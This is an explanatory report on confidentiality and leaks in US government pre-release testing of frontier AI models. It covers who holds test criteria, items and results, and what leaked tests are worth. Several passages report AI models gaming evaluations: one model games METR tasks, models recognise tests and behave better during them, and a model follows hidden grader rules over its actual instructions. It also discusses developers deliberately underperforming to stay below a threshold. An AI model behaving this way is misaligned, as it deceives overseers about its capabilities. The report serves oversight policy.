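# Confidentiality and information leaks in government testing of AI models before release

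## How governments test AI models before release

Pre-deployment testing is government testing of an advanced AI model before its developer releases it, mainly to learn whether the model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. The practice is new, and in the United States, home to most of the leading developers, it relies on voluntary arrangements between the companies and the executive branch. No statute specifies how the tests should be run.

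Officials who test AI models know the test questions, the passing score, the results, and any secrets that developers shared for the test. An official who gave any of this to a developer without authority might help the company prepare for the test or reveal what a competitor is about to release. How far the law would prevent or punish such a leak depends partly on which office the official works for and on the terms under which that office received the information. In the United States, both have changed repeatedly since the spring of 2026.

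### One test from start to finish

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has done most of the American testing. It is a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST's announcement of May 5, 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, briefly describes how CAISI works.

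The developer first agrees to give CAISI access to the model. Before release, it lets CAISI's staff use the model, and often supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version refuses many dangerous requests, so testing only that version would show how well the model refuses but little about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals. Testing the less restricted version means that a government office has a more dangerous product than ordinary customers will get.

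The testers then give the model test items (individual questions, tasks or attack scenarios) and score its responses. For hacking ability, an item might be a program with a hidden flaw, and the score might be how often the model turns the flaw into a working attack. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Some of the work can happen on classified systems. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* stated that classified testing would take place, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" it.

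After scoring a model, the testers can tell the developer what they found, and the company may fix problems before release. This feedback is authorised, since the developer agreed to it and NIST lists product improvements among the purposes of the agreements. Other officials can also learn the findings. Until June 2026, CAISI also published some of its assessments, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek, which was already public. Nextgov/FCW noted that CAISI judged DeepSeek weak on accuracy, security and cost efficiency.

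### The agreements with developers

The first agreements date from 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the unit was called the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed that NIST would "receive access to major new models" before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service, which advises Congress, noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI after Donald Trump returned to office.

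In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the new administration's AI policy. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. NIST mentioned pre-release tests, post-release assessments and other research together, and did not say how many of the evaluations were of each kind.

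Five competing companies had agreements with the same small office, CAISI. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its 2026 funds at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan. An office of that size probably has limited ability to separate the people who see one company's model from those who see another's. Congress has also not written CAISI's duties into law. A bill that would do so, the AI Security and Innovation Act, had reached the House Science Committee by the end of June 2026.

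### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order to set up a second system alongside CAISI's. Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build it. The NSA is the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, and CISA is part of Homeland Security. NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

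Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models meet it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and others from the Defense Department. The scope is narrower than CAISI's, since skill with pathogens, for example, would not count towards designation. Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and they decide what is appropriate.

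Section 3(b) sets out a voluntary framework for companies. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can repair their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The 30-day window ends at the release to partners, which may well come before public release, though news accounts often say it ends at public release.

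Access under the framework is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will misuse it, and this is the closest the order comes to addressing leaks by officials. The protection is thin, because the order does not define "appropriate" or set a penalty, and it leaves the actual requirements to the framework, which the administration has not published. The requirements also cover the developer's model, while the benchmarks and the threshold depend on classification for their protection. Section 5 includes the standard statement that the order creates no right enforceable against the government or its employees, so a developer whose secrets leaked could not sue under the order itself.

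The order also says it does not create mandatory licensing. Companies that take part still disclose a good deal about their models. The Congressional Research Service expected "more probing questions" about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It also warned that keeping so much sensitive detail in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

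### Secrecy and the pull of the White House

Within about a week of the signing, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times carried the Journal's report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. White House officials also had CAISI take down its May announcement. CAISI continued testing, but results it might previously have published now stayed inside the government.

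On June 12 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, sent Anthropic a directive that led it to suspend worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30, according to the chronology in Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a nonprofit that wants the government's rules made public. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before the suspension, though Transformer judged that CAISI's findings had little influence on the decision. Also in June, OpenAI showed officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. At the government's request, it began with a limited preview on June 26, according to a company statement that Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*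 reproduces. The administration therefore had OpenAI's release plans while it was deciding when Anthropic, a direct rival, could sell its own models again.

On August 3 a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reported that the framework itself is not classified, but that the White House declined to publish it, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. If The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) correctly relayed reporting by the news site Axios, reviewed models sit in secure environments that several administration officials can access, and open-source models are exempt. However, the article also called the framework classified, which contradicts the White House official. In September, CBS News' *White House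 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. One review is known because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned submitting the company's Astra model. In early November the administration was still refusing to produce key framework documents in the Protect Democracy case, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

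CAISI meanwhile changed its name and, informally, who it answered to. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes Trump's September order that agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new wording by September 30. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

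News of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House emerged on October 12. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, whom Lutnick had invited six months earlier to help manage the unit. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites The Information, which cited unnamed officials. On November 8 the Associated Press added that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Its story, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials. The centre had no permanent leader by then. The White House had removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April, four days into the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of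 NIST was filling in.

An informal reporting line makes it harder to tell a leak from an authorised briefing. A tester who briefs a White House aide on an unreleased model has not leaked anything if the aide is authorised to hear it, but no public document specifies which aides are authorised.

The group with access to government testing information may grow again. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. It answers directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Government officials have since met the AI companies, which promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*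 (2026) reported in early December. Because those auditors will work for the companies, what they learn will not be government testing information, even if it looks similar.

### Who holds testing information

Protect Democracy complained of "almost no public indication of the administrative architecture" behind the reviews. Any list of who holds testing information has to be pieced together from the order, NIST's announcement and press reports. An office with a role in the process probably has some of this information, but its role doesn't prove which parts.

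There is less evidence about two of the groups, the TRAINS Taskforce and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This report takes the Taskforce's membership from an unsigned post, Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026). The evidence on the Office comes from 132 pages of almost entirely redacted records that the government released in September. Marcus (2026) observed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records do show that Kratsios and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, were involved in the discussions.

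| Holder | Part in testing | What it has, or probably has |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (now CAISSI) | Tests models under agreements with five developers | Test items, results, and developer material such as models without safeguards |
| NSA | Co-develops the classified benchmarks; its director designates covered frontier models | Benchmarks, threshold and results |
| CISA | Co-develops the benchmarks and framework; its director advises on designations | Benchmarks and threshold; probably results |
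| Treasury | Shares the lead on section 3; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE | Framework terms; probably the threshold |
| Office of the National Cyber Director; Office of Science and Technology Policy | Their heads advise on designations and, by press accounts, help manage CAISI | Framework documents; probably results and release plans |
| Chief of staff's office; Super Intelligence Force | Consulting role under the order; policy coordination | Unknown |
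| Bureau of Industry and Security | Issued the June directive to Anthropic | Probably findings on the models concerned |
| Other TRAINS members, including Defense, Energy and the National Institutes of Health | Supply evaluators and feedback | Items and results from tests they join |
| Contractors | No public role, though agencies often hire outside firms for technical work | Whatever the hiring agency gives them |

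Contractors are the hardest group to classify, because neither the order nor NIST's announcement mentions them. A contractor's employee who ran test items for an agency would know as much as an official doing the same work, but would not be subject to all the same ethics rules.

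## What testing information is and what counts as a leak

Testing information is everything nonpublic that a government tester holds because of a test. It falls into four kinds.

Test criteria are what the agency measures, how it scores the answers, and the threshold at which a model passes, fails or becomes a covered frontier model. Test items are the questions and tasks. If testers give a model a flawed program and ask the model to break into it, the program is an item, and a rule that the model must succeed within ten attempts is a criterion. Results are the scores, the model's recorded answers and the testers' conclusions. Developer material is what the company provides for the test, such as access to the unreleased model, safeguard designs and release plans.

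The table gives the usual position for each kind of information, though an agreement with a particular developer can change it. The last three rows show who is harmed if an unauthorized person gets the information.

| | Test criteria | Test items | Results | Developer material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it | The testing agency | Usually the agency, sometimes the developer | The agency, by running the developer's model | The developer |
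| Who may see it | Officials who design the test or decide on designation | Testers who run the items | Testers, officials who act on the findings, and the tested developer as far as the programme allows | Testers who need it for that test |
| How long it stays sensitive | Until the agency publishes or replaces it | Until the agency stops using the item; longer if it describes a usable attack | Until publication; for a flaw, until the developer repairs it | Release plans until the announcement; trade secrets while they remain secret |
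| Harm if the tested developer gets it | The public, which relies on the test, and rivals that did not get it | The same | Usually slight, unless the company gets it early enough to influence a decision | None, since the developer already has it |
| Harm if a rival gets it | The public, when the rival's own model comes up for testing | The same | The tested developer | The developer that supplied it |
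| Harm if an outsider gets it | The public, if the criteria then reach a developer | The public, if the item helps an attacker | The tested developer, and the public if a flaw is still open | The developer, and the public if it helps someone get round safeguards |

Test criteria can leak before there is a model to test. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote and approved its experiments, scoring rules and draft reports before a model arrived because release schedules were tight, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Under its earlier name, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it kept the details of its methods confidential because a developer who knew them might manipulate the test.

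Testers do not always write the test items. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a British test of the safeguards on its GPT-5.5 model, in which the testers used malicious queries that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI could not have learned anything from a leak of its own queries, but a rival might have. The testers found one attack pattern that got past the safeguards across those queries. That pattern is a test result, and an outsider who obtained it before OpenAI fixed the weakness could have used it straight away.

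Developer material can include details of a company's safeguards. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists what companies could show an outside evaluator. The most cautious company would give only a list of the protections in place. A more open one would add the thresholds at which its filters are triggered, and the most open would also provide the filters and the hostile prompts it used to train the model to refuse. Rivals could copy some of this, and attackers could use it to plan a way round the filters. Testers can also work out things the company never told them. For example, a tester who sees the probability a model gives each possible next word can sometimes calculate details of the model's size and design.

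Even the existence of a test can be sensitive, since it suggests that a release is near. The AI Security Institute used one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-release exercise. Some companies are also guarded about their private testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observed that Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside assessments without naming who carried them out.

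It is less obvious who owns the results, because the agency produces them but the secrets they contain are about the company's product. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with private assessors. They treat an unreleased model's outputs and the assessor's own work product as OpenAI's confidential information. In one extract, the duty of confidence ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The contracts show what a developer asks for when it can set the terms itself, but OpenAI mentions its work with CAISI separately, so the government agreements may well have different terms.

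### Leaks and authorised feedback

A leak is the disclosure of testing information to someone who is not authorised to have it, or not authorised to have it yet. The official's motive does not matter, so a careless remark counts as a leak, as does a sale. Whether the recipient gains anything affects how serious the leak is, but not whether it is a leak. A leak in this sense does not necessarily break a law.

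Authorised feedback is the results or advice that testers give the tested developer under the programme's terms. Testers are meant to give a lot of it, because NIST wants CAISI's tests to lead to better products and a company must know about a weakness to fix it. A rule barring officials from discussing tests with developers would therefore defeat much of the purpose of testing.

Executive Order 14409 is vaguer. Section 3(a) provides for "sharing such assessments with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", which most naturally means that officials may share what they found about a model. The clause does not mention sharing the benchmarks or the threshold, and an official who disclosed either would need some other authority.

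The clause also does not limit each developer to assessments of its own models. Read literally, it would let an agency tell OpenAI how an Anthropic model had scored, if the agency thought this appropriate. The framework's unpublished nondisclosure terms may rule that out.

Whether a disclosure is authorised can depend on when it is made as well as who is involved. In September 2026 American officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If the report is right, a CAISI tester who described one of those models to a British colleague before US testing was complete would have leaked developer material, though the same conversation might have been proper afterwards.

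Some of the people authorised to see testing information may not be government employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, invited outside experts to join as guest researchers or through nonprofit collaborations. It does not say which of them, if any, would work on unreleased models.

### Five hard cases

If an official tells a company's engineer over lunch what score would make the company's next model a covered frontier model, the official has leaked test criteria, even though no document changed hands. A hint also counts if it lets the engineer work out the number. For example, "you were two points under" is enough for someone who knows the company's score. It would not be a leak if the agency had decided to tell developers the threshold. The AI Security Institute wrote that it wanted to establish a shared framework for thresholds, and a tester could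 quote an agreed threshold to the companies that had agreed to it without leaking anything.

Authorised answers also gradually reveal the threshold. If the NSA designates a model that scores 70 on a public hacking test and declines to designate one that scores 60, a company that knows both decisions can guess that the threshold is between those scores. This would work only if the public test tracked the classified one fairly well. A developer with many models under review would get more of these clues than a developer with one, even if no official did anything wrong.

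A debrief on a failure is harder to judge, because a tester who explains that the model helped with an attack it should have refused also reveals the test item. It helps to ask what the developer needs to know in order to act. Engineers generally have to see the attack that got past a safeguard to repair it, and the AI Security Institute cites feedback on specific attacks as an example of how testing improves models. But if testers find that a model can break into a certain class of software, the company can tighten its safeguards without knowing which program they used. Naming the program would go beyond the purpose of the feedback and be a leak unless the testing programme allowed it.

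The institute said in the same post that it still had to work out with companies how much to share without revealing its full method. NIST's announcement does not specify how much detail CAISI's testers may share either. Unless the agreements or internal rules do, a tester could share too much without realizing it.

In another case, the developer learns its result on Monday and the agency's leadership learns it on Tuesday. Leaders will often be the last to hear, because technical staff on both sides talk throughout a test. If the programme lets testers report directly to the company, the Monday conversation is authorised feedback, though the order is awkward. If the leadership has to approve results before they go out, the conversation is a leak, even though the company would have received the same result a day later.

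Telling a company its score even a day early can matter. Under the executive order, the NSA director consults several other officials before designating a model, and a company that already had the score could lobby those officials before they saw it. Leaders might also have decided to withhold part of the finding from the company. The British institute was still working out how to tell developers about findings that might be relevant to national security.

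Early results can also be wrong. OpenAI recounts that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had gamed some of the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A company that heard only the first figure might have planned around a capability its model did not have.

Feedback can be unequal without a leak. Suppose CAISI sends one developer a page of scores and gives its rival a week of meetings on how to fix each weakness. Officials were authorised to give both companies what they received, but the rival got much more help. There may be good reasons for the difference, such as one model having more weaknesses or one company asking more questions. A company that gives testers more access and time is also likely to get more feedback, and the access and time that companies give vary.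 Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the British institute, had less than a week with the model, while the European Union's code of practice for AI companies considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

Favouritism would look much the same from outside. The order's phrase "as appropriate" does not require officials to treat developers alike, and companies do not normally see what their rivals receive. An official might use that discretion to help a friend's company without making any unauthorised disclosure. Rules against leaks would not cover such a case, so it would have to fall under rules on conflicts of interest and equal treatment. The same concern applies to the drafting of the framework, since any developer that the White House did not consult had less warning of what was coming than the three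 that commented on the draft.

In the last case, an official describes one developer's safeguard to a rival. Without the first developer's consent, this is a leak of developer material, even if the official only wants to make the rival's model safer. The public might benefit from the rival's better safeguard, but developers choose how much to show the government, and a company whose designs reached its competitors would have good reason to show less next time.

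Most real cases will be less blatant than that. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies may unintentionally pass on tacit knowledge. A CAISI tester who has seen five developers' models will have formed opinions from them about which safeguards work. Suggesting that a developer screen its model's reasoning as well as its answers might be ordinary professional advice, or it might disclose what a competitor does. A reasonable standard is whether the tester could have given the same advice using only public sources and general experience. OpenAI's contracts with private assessors similarly exempt information that is already public or that the assessor already had.

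### Test items on the developer's servers

Test items can reach a developer without any official disclosing them. When a model runs on the developer's computers, testers have to send each item there. The developer's systems can log the item and the model's answer, and employees with access to the logs can read both. The text might also end up in the training data for a later model.

Logs of longer tasks reveal more. The AI Security Institute widely uses exercises in which a model must find a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer. The model issues one command at a time, and the testers' software sends back the target's response before the next command. A log of a successful run would therefore contain the task, much of the target's behaviour and a worked solution. The developer could also see whether the model had found the flag, and so learn the result before the testers reported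 it.

In this arrangement the agency keeps the threshold to itself, but the scoring rules may reach another company. The institute uses language models to grade some answers against expert-written scoring guides, and it does not say whose models it uses. If the grader ran on another company's servers, that company could receive the question, the scoring guide and the unreleased model's answer together.

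Whether any of this is a leak depends on the terms of access. If the agency allows the company to process the items but not to keep or read them, an employee who opens the log obtains testing information without authority, even though no official was disloyal. If the terms don't cover keeping or reading the items, the company has them without having broken a promise.

The fullest published promise is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, under which companies that sign the code of practice commit not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of outside test runs without the evaluators' express permission. The code is voluntary, and the commitment covers the independent evaluations that the code asks companies to arrange. A CAISI test probably would not count as one. In its 2024 post, the British institute named "non-logging guarantees" as one way to protect its tests,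 but did not say that it had obtained any.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in how they keep customers' prompts. OpenAI offers eligible business customers zero data retention, meaning it keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives one exception, for images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. The company said in 2025 that it had also given private assessors zero retention "where needed". Its newer monitoring system checks for misuse across several requests and sends staff only the category and severity of an alert. A government hacking test consists of the kind of requests this system is designed to detect. Under those terms, OpenAI's staff would not see the test items, but they might well learn that someone was testing the model's hacking ability.

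Anthropic took the opposite course when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic required customers to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, but would not train on the data and would log any human access to it. Anthropic said retention was essential for detecting attackers who spread their work over many requests, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

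The policy soon led the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, to decline to run its verified tests on Fable 5, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. The value of the foundation's reasoning tests depends on keeping some of the tasks private. Because it has to send those tasks to the servers of the companies whose models it tests, it requires a zero-retention agreement from every company. It said it would publish results for Fable 5 if it could test without handing over the questions. A private foundation loses little by refusing, but a government office that has to judge a model before release has a harder choice, since refusing would leave the model untested.

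Anthropic relaxed the policy in September after business customers objected. The company's own terms show a smaller change than the reversal described in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set a default minimum retention period of 30 days for its strongest models. For a limited time, eligible customers could get zero retention for their own internal business use of the Fable models. The page does not offer this for the Mythos models, which only approved partners can use, and it does not mention government testers.

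Public documents therefore do not show whether American developers keep the government's test items. NIST's announcement of the May agreements does not mention logs. CAISI may have negotiated private terms that forbid logging, and it would have good reason to ask for them because it depends on reusable tests. The NSA has a stronger reason, since sending classified benchmarks through an ordinary commercial service would put classified text on a company's servers, so it presumably tests in a secure environment.

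Running the model on government computers would keep the items away from the developer. But the agency would then hold a copy of the model, which is probably the most valuable material a developer has. CAISI has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to research ways of testing a model while keeping the model, the data or the test confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

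## What leaked criteria and results are worth

A test item is useful because it represents many requests that the testers will never try. If a model refuses 84% of a fair sample of harmful requests, it will probably refuse about 84% of similar requests from the public. That reasoning fails once the developer knows what is in the sample, because it can then raise the score without much changing how the model responds to other requests.

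The most direct way for a company to exploit leaked test items is to train its model on them until it answers correctly. The company can also fix only the failures that the test will reveal, and it may need only the criteria to do so. For example, if engineers know that a safeguard test uses only English requests, they can put off fixing weaknesses in other languages. The company can also test several versions of its model on the leaked items and submit whichever scores best, which requires no extra training.

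### A safeguard test with 200 requests

Suppose an agency sends a model 200 harmful requests and passes it if it refuses at least 180 (90%). The model's true refusal rate is 84%, so on average it will refuse 168. The number varies by chance between sets of requests, with a standard deviation of about 5. The passing mark is more than two standard deviations above the average, so the model passes about 1 time in 100.

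If half the requests leak, the company has about 16 answers to repair, because the model would have refused about 84 of those 100 requests anyway. After the repairs, the model refuses all 100 leaked requests and, on average, 84 of the other 100. Its expected score is 92%, and it passes about 9 times in 10.

The public gains very little from the repairs, because the model still answers 16% of harmful requests that were not among the leaked 100.

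| Requests leaked and repaired | Expected score | Chance of passing | Refusal rate on new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 1% | 84% |
| 50 | 88% | 22% | 84% |
| 75 | 90% | 56% | 84% |
| 100 | 92% | 89% | 84% |

These figures assume that the model's answers are independent of one another, that every repair works, and that no repair helps with any other request. Under these assumptions, a fairly small leak can matter if the model is already near the pass mark. Leaking fifty requests, a quarter of the test, raises the chance of passing from about 1% to 22%.

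A company could also gain from seeing scores without seeing any requests. Suppose it had ten equally good versions of the model, which failed independently. If it learned how each one scored and submitted only the best result, it would have about a 1 in 10 chance of passing.

### When a developer wants a low score

A developer may prefer to score below the threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. A company racing a rival to release a model might want to avoid having it designated a covered frontier model, because the government's early access period could delay the launch.

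Suppose the threshold is 50 out of 100 hacking tasks and the model can complete 60. If the company obtained 11 of the tasks that its model can complete, it could train the model to fail them and score 49, leaving it as capable as before against any other target. A company that knew only the threshold could submit an earlier, weaker version and continue training it after the assessment, though the framework's unpublished terms may require a new test in that case.

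This kind of cheating would be hard to spot with the usual checks for leaked items, which look for suspiciously high scores. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a separate problem, which is that models can recognise tests and behave better during them even without a leak.

### What happens when models train on the test

Most evidence on exposure comes from public benchmarks, fixed sets of test items that researchers use to compare models. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated when its items get into a model's training data.

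*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) directly measures how much contamination can raise benchmark scores. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 15,000 ordinary examples and another on 10,000 ordinary examples plus six complete benchmarks, repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean copy 42.5%. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million ordinary examples, reached 61.2%. About 3,700 benchmark examples, counting repeats, gave more than half the improvement gained from 80 times as much clean data. Contamination raised the score from 21.7% to 40% on one set of competition mathematics problems but did not change it on another.

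A leak might give a company only some of the test items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, split benchmarks in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on one half and tested it on both. When the model trained on exact copies of problems from the programming benchmark MBPP, its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 63% on the half used in training, but only from 46.4% to 48.8% on the unseen half. These results are close to the assumption in the worked example.

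On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, accuracy rose from 66% to about 87% on both halves. If a safeguard test worked like MuSR, fixing the model's answers to the leaked requests would also improve its answers to the others, and the expected score would be higher than 92%. Whether the public also benefited would depend on how far the improvement spread. The higher score would be accurate if the model became better at refusing harmful requests in general, but misleading if it only became better at refusing requests written in the agency's style.

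Spiesberger and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart with a related set of detective puzzles, and found no improvement. However, the model was already scoring close to chance on those puzzles, so this is weak evidence that the gain was limited to MuSR. In the programming experiment, training on reworded problems did raise the score on a second benchmark, from 55.3% to 67%.

Reworded problems can also get past the filters developers use to remove benchmark items from training data, because those filters mostly look for matching text. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filtering methods on known near-copies, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them. If an engineer heard a few test items described and wrote similar ones for training, such a filter would probably catch none of them.

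### Scores, rankings and hidden rules

Contamination can inflate every company's scores while leaving the rankings roughly right. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared 47 public models' scores on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. A model should do about equally well on both if it has the skill, but worse on the paraphrase if it has memorised the original. The two sets of questions ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places.

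They checked the method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test questions raised accuracy on the originals by about 19 percentage points relative to the paraphrases, after a correction for the paraphrases' difficulty. On a benchmark of school mathematics problems, one model fell 10 places when the paraphrases replaced the originals, and another, trained more aggressively, fell 17.

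The stable rankings give a government tester little reassurance, because whether a model passes depends on its own score, even if every other model gained as much. A leak from an official would also probably reach only one company, and Xiao and Cheng found that rankings change in that case. The method also missed all eight models trained on paraphrased questions, although comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions did identify those models.

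The 47 models were mostly from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four recent Chinese models on 20 benchmarks. After answering one question, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base sometimes wrote out the next questions from the same test in order, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in one programming benchmark this way, and in one case copied a typo.

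The researchers then recalculated each model's average, counting every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. The adjusted average probably understates ERNIE's ability, because the model could presumably have solved some of the items without having seen them.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also has evidence about leaked criteria, which are harder to study because most benchmarks publish theirs. Terminal-Bench, a test of how well models work at a computer's command line, uses grading rules that the model is not shown. In earlier work that the paper describes and partly repeats, Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, stated some of these rules in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. When the researchers changed a task so that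 it contradicted a hidden rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the rule.

In one task the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions did not specify how high or low each voice could go, but when the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the grader checked. The experiments do not show how the rules reached the model, but they suggest that a model can learn what a grader rewards closely enough to put it ahead of the actual instructions, which would be a serious fault in a model that had just passed a safety test.

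### Choosing which version to submit

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, provides the best evidence on private access to scores. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons from between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and published a score only for the one they chose. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

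To see how much this helped, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

Arena, which runs the site, disputed much of the study. It said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that the gap between the identical copies was within the normal margin of error. By its own analysis, choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in after release.

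The reply is right about the margin of error, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that error. The argument about new votes is stronger, but it would not apply to a government agency that tests a model once before release. The agency does not receive thousands of new judgements afterwards, so a lucky score would stand unless someone ordered a new test.

Companies also got many of the site's prompts, because their servers answered them. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts graded by a language model, so the result is weak evidence of how real people would vote. However, some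 government tests are fairly similar to a fixed set of prompts graded by software.

Llama 4 also shows why testers need to know which version of a model they are testing. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the published results "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. A developer that knew a government test's criteria could similarly submit a version tuned for the test and release a different one, unless the agency checked that the two matched.

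### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A developer can also get the questions by paying for them. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing advanced models. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing.

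Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that an AI company was funding the work. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and did so only when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not explain who could see what. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the online post that brought the matter to wider attention, includes Epoch's response that a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems.

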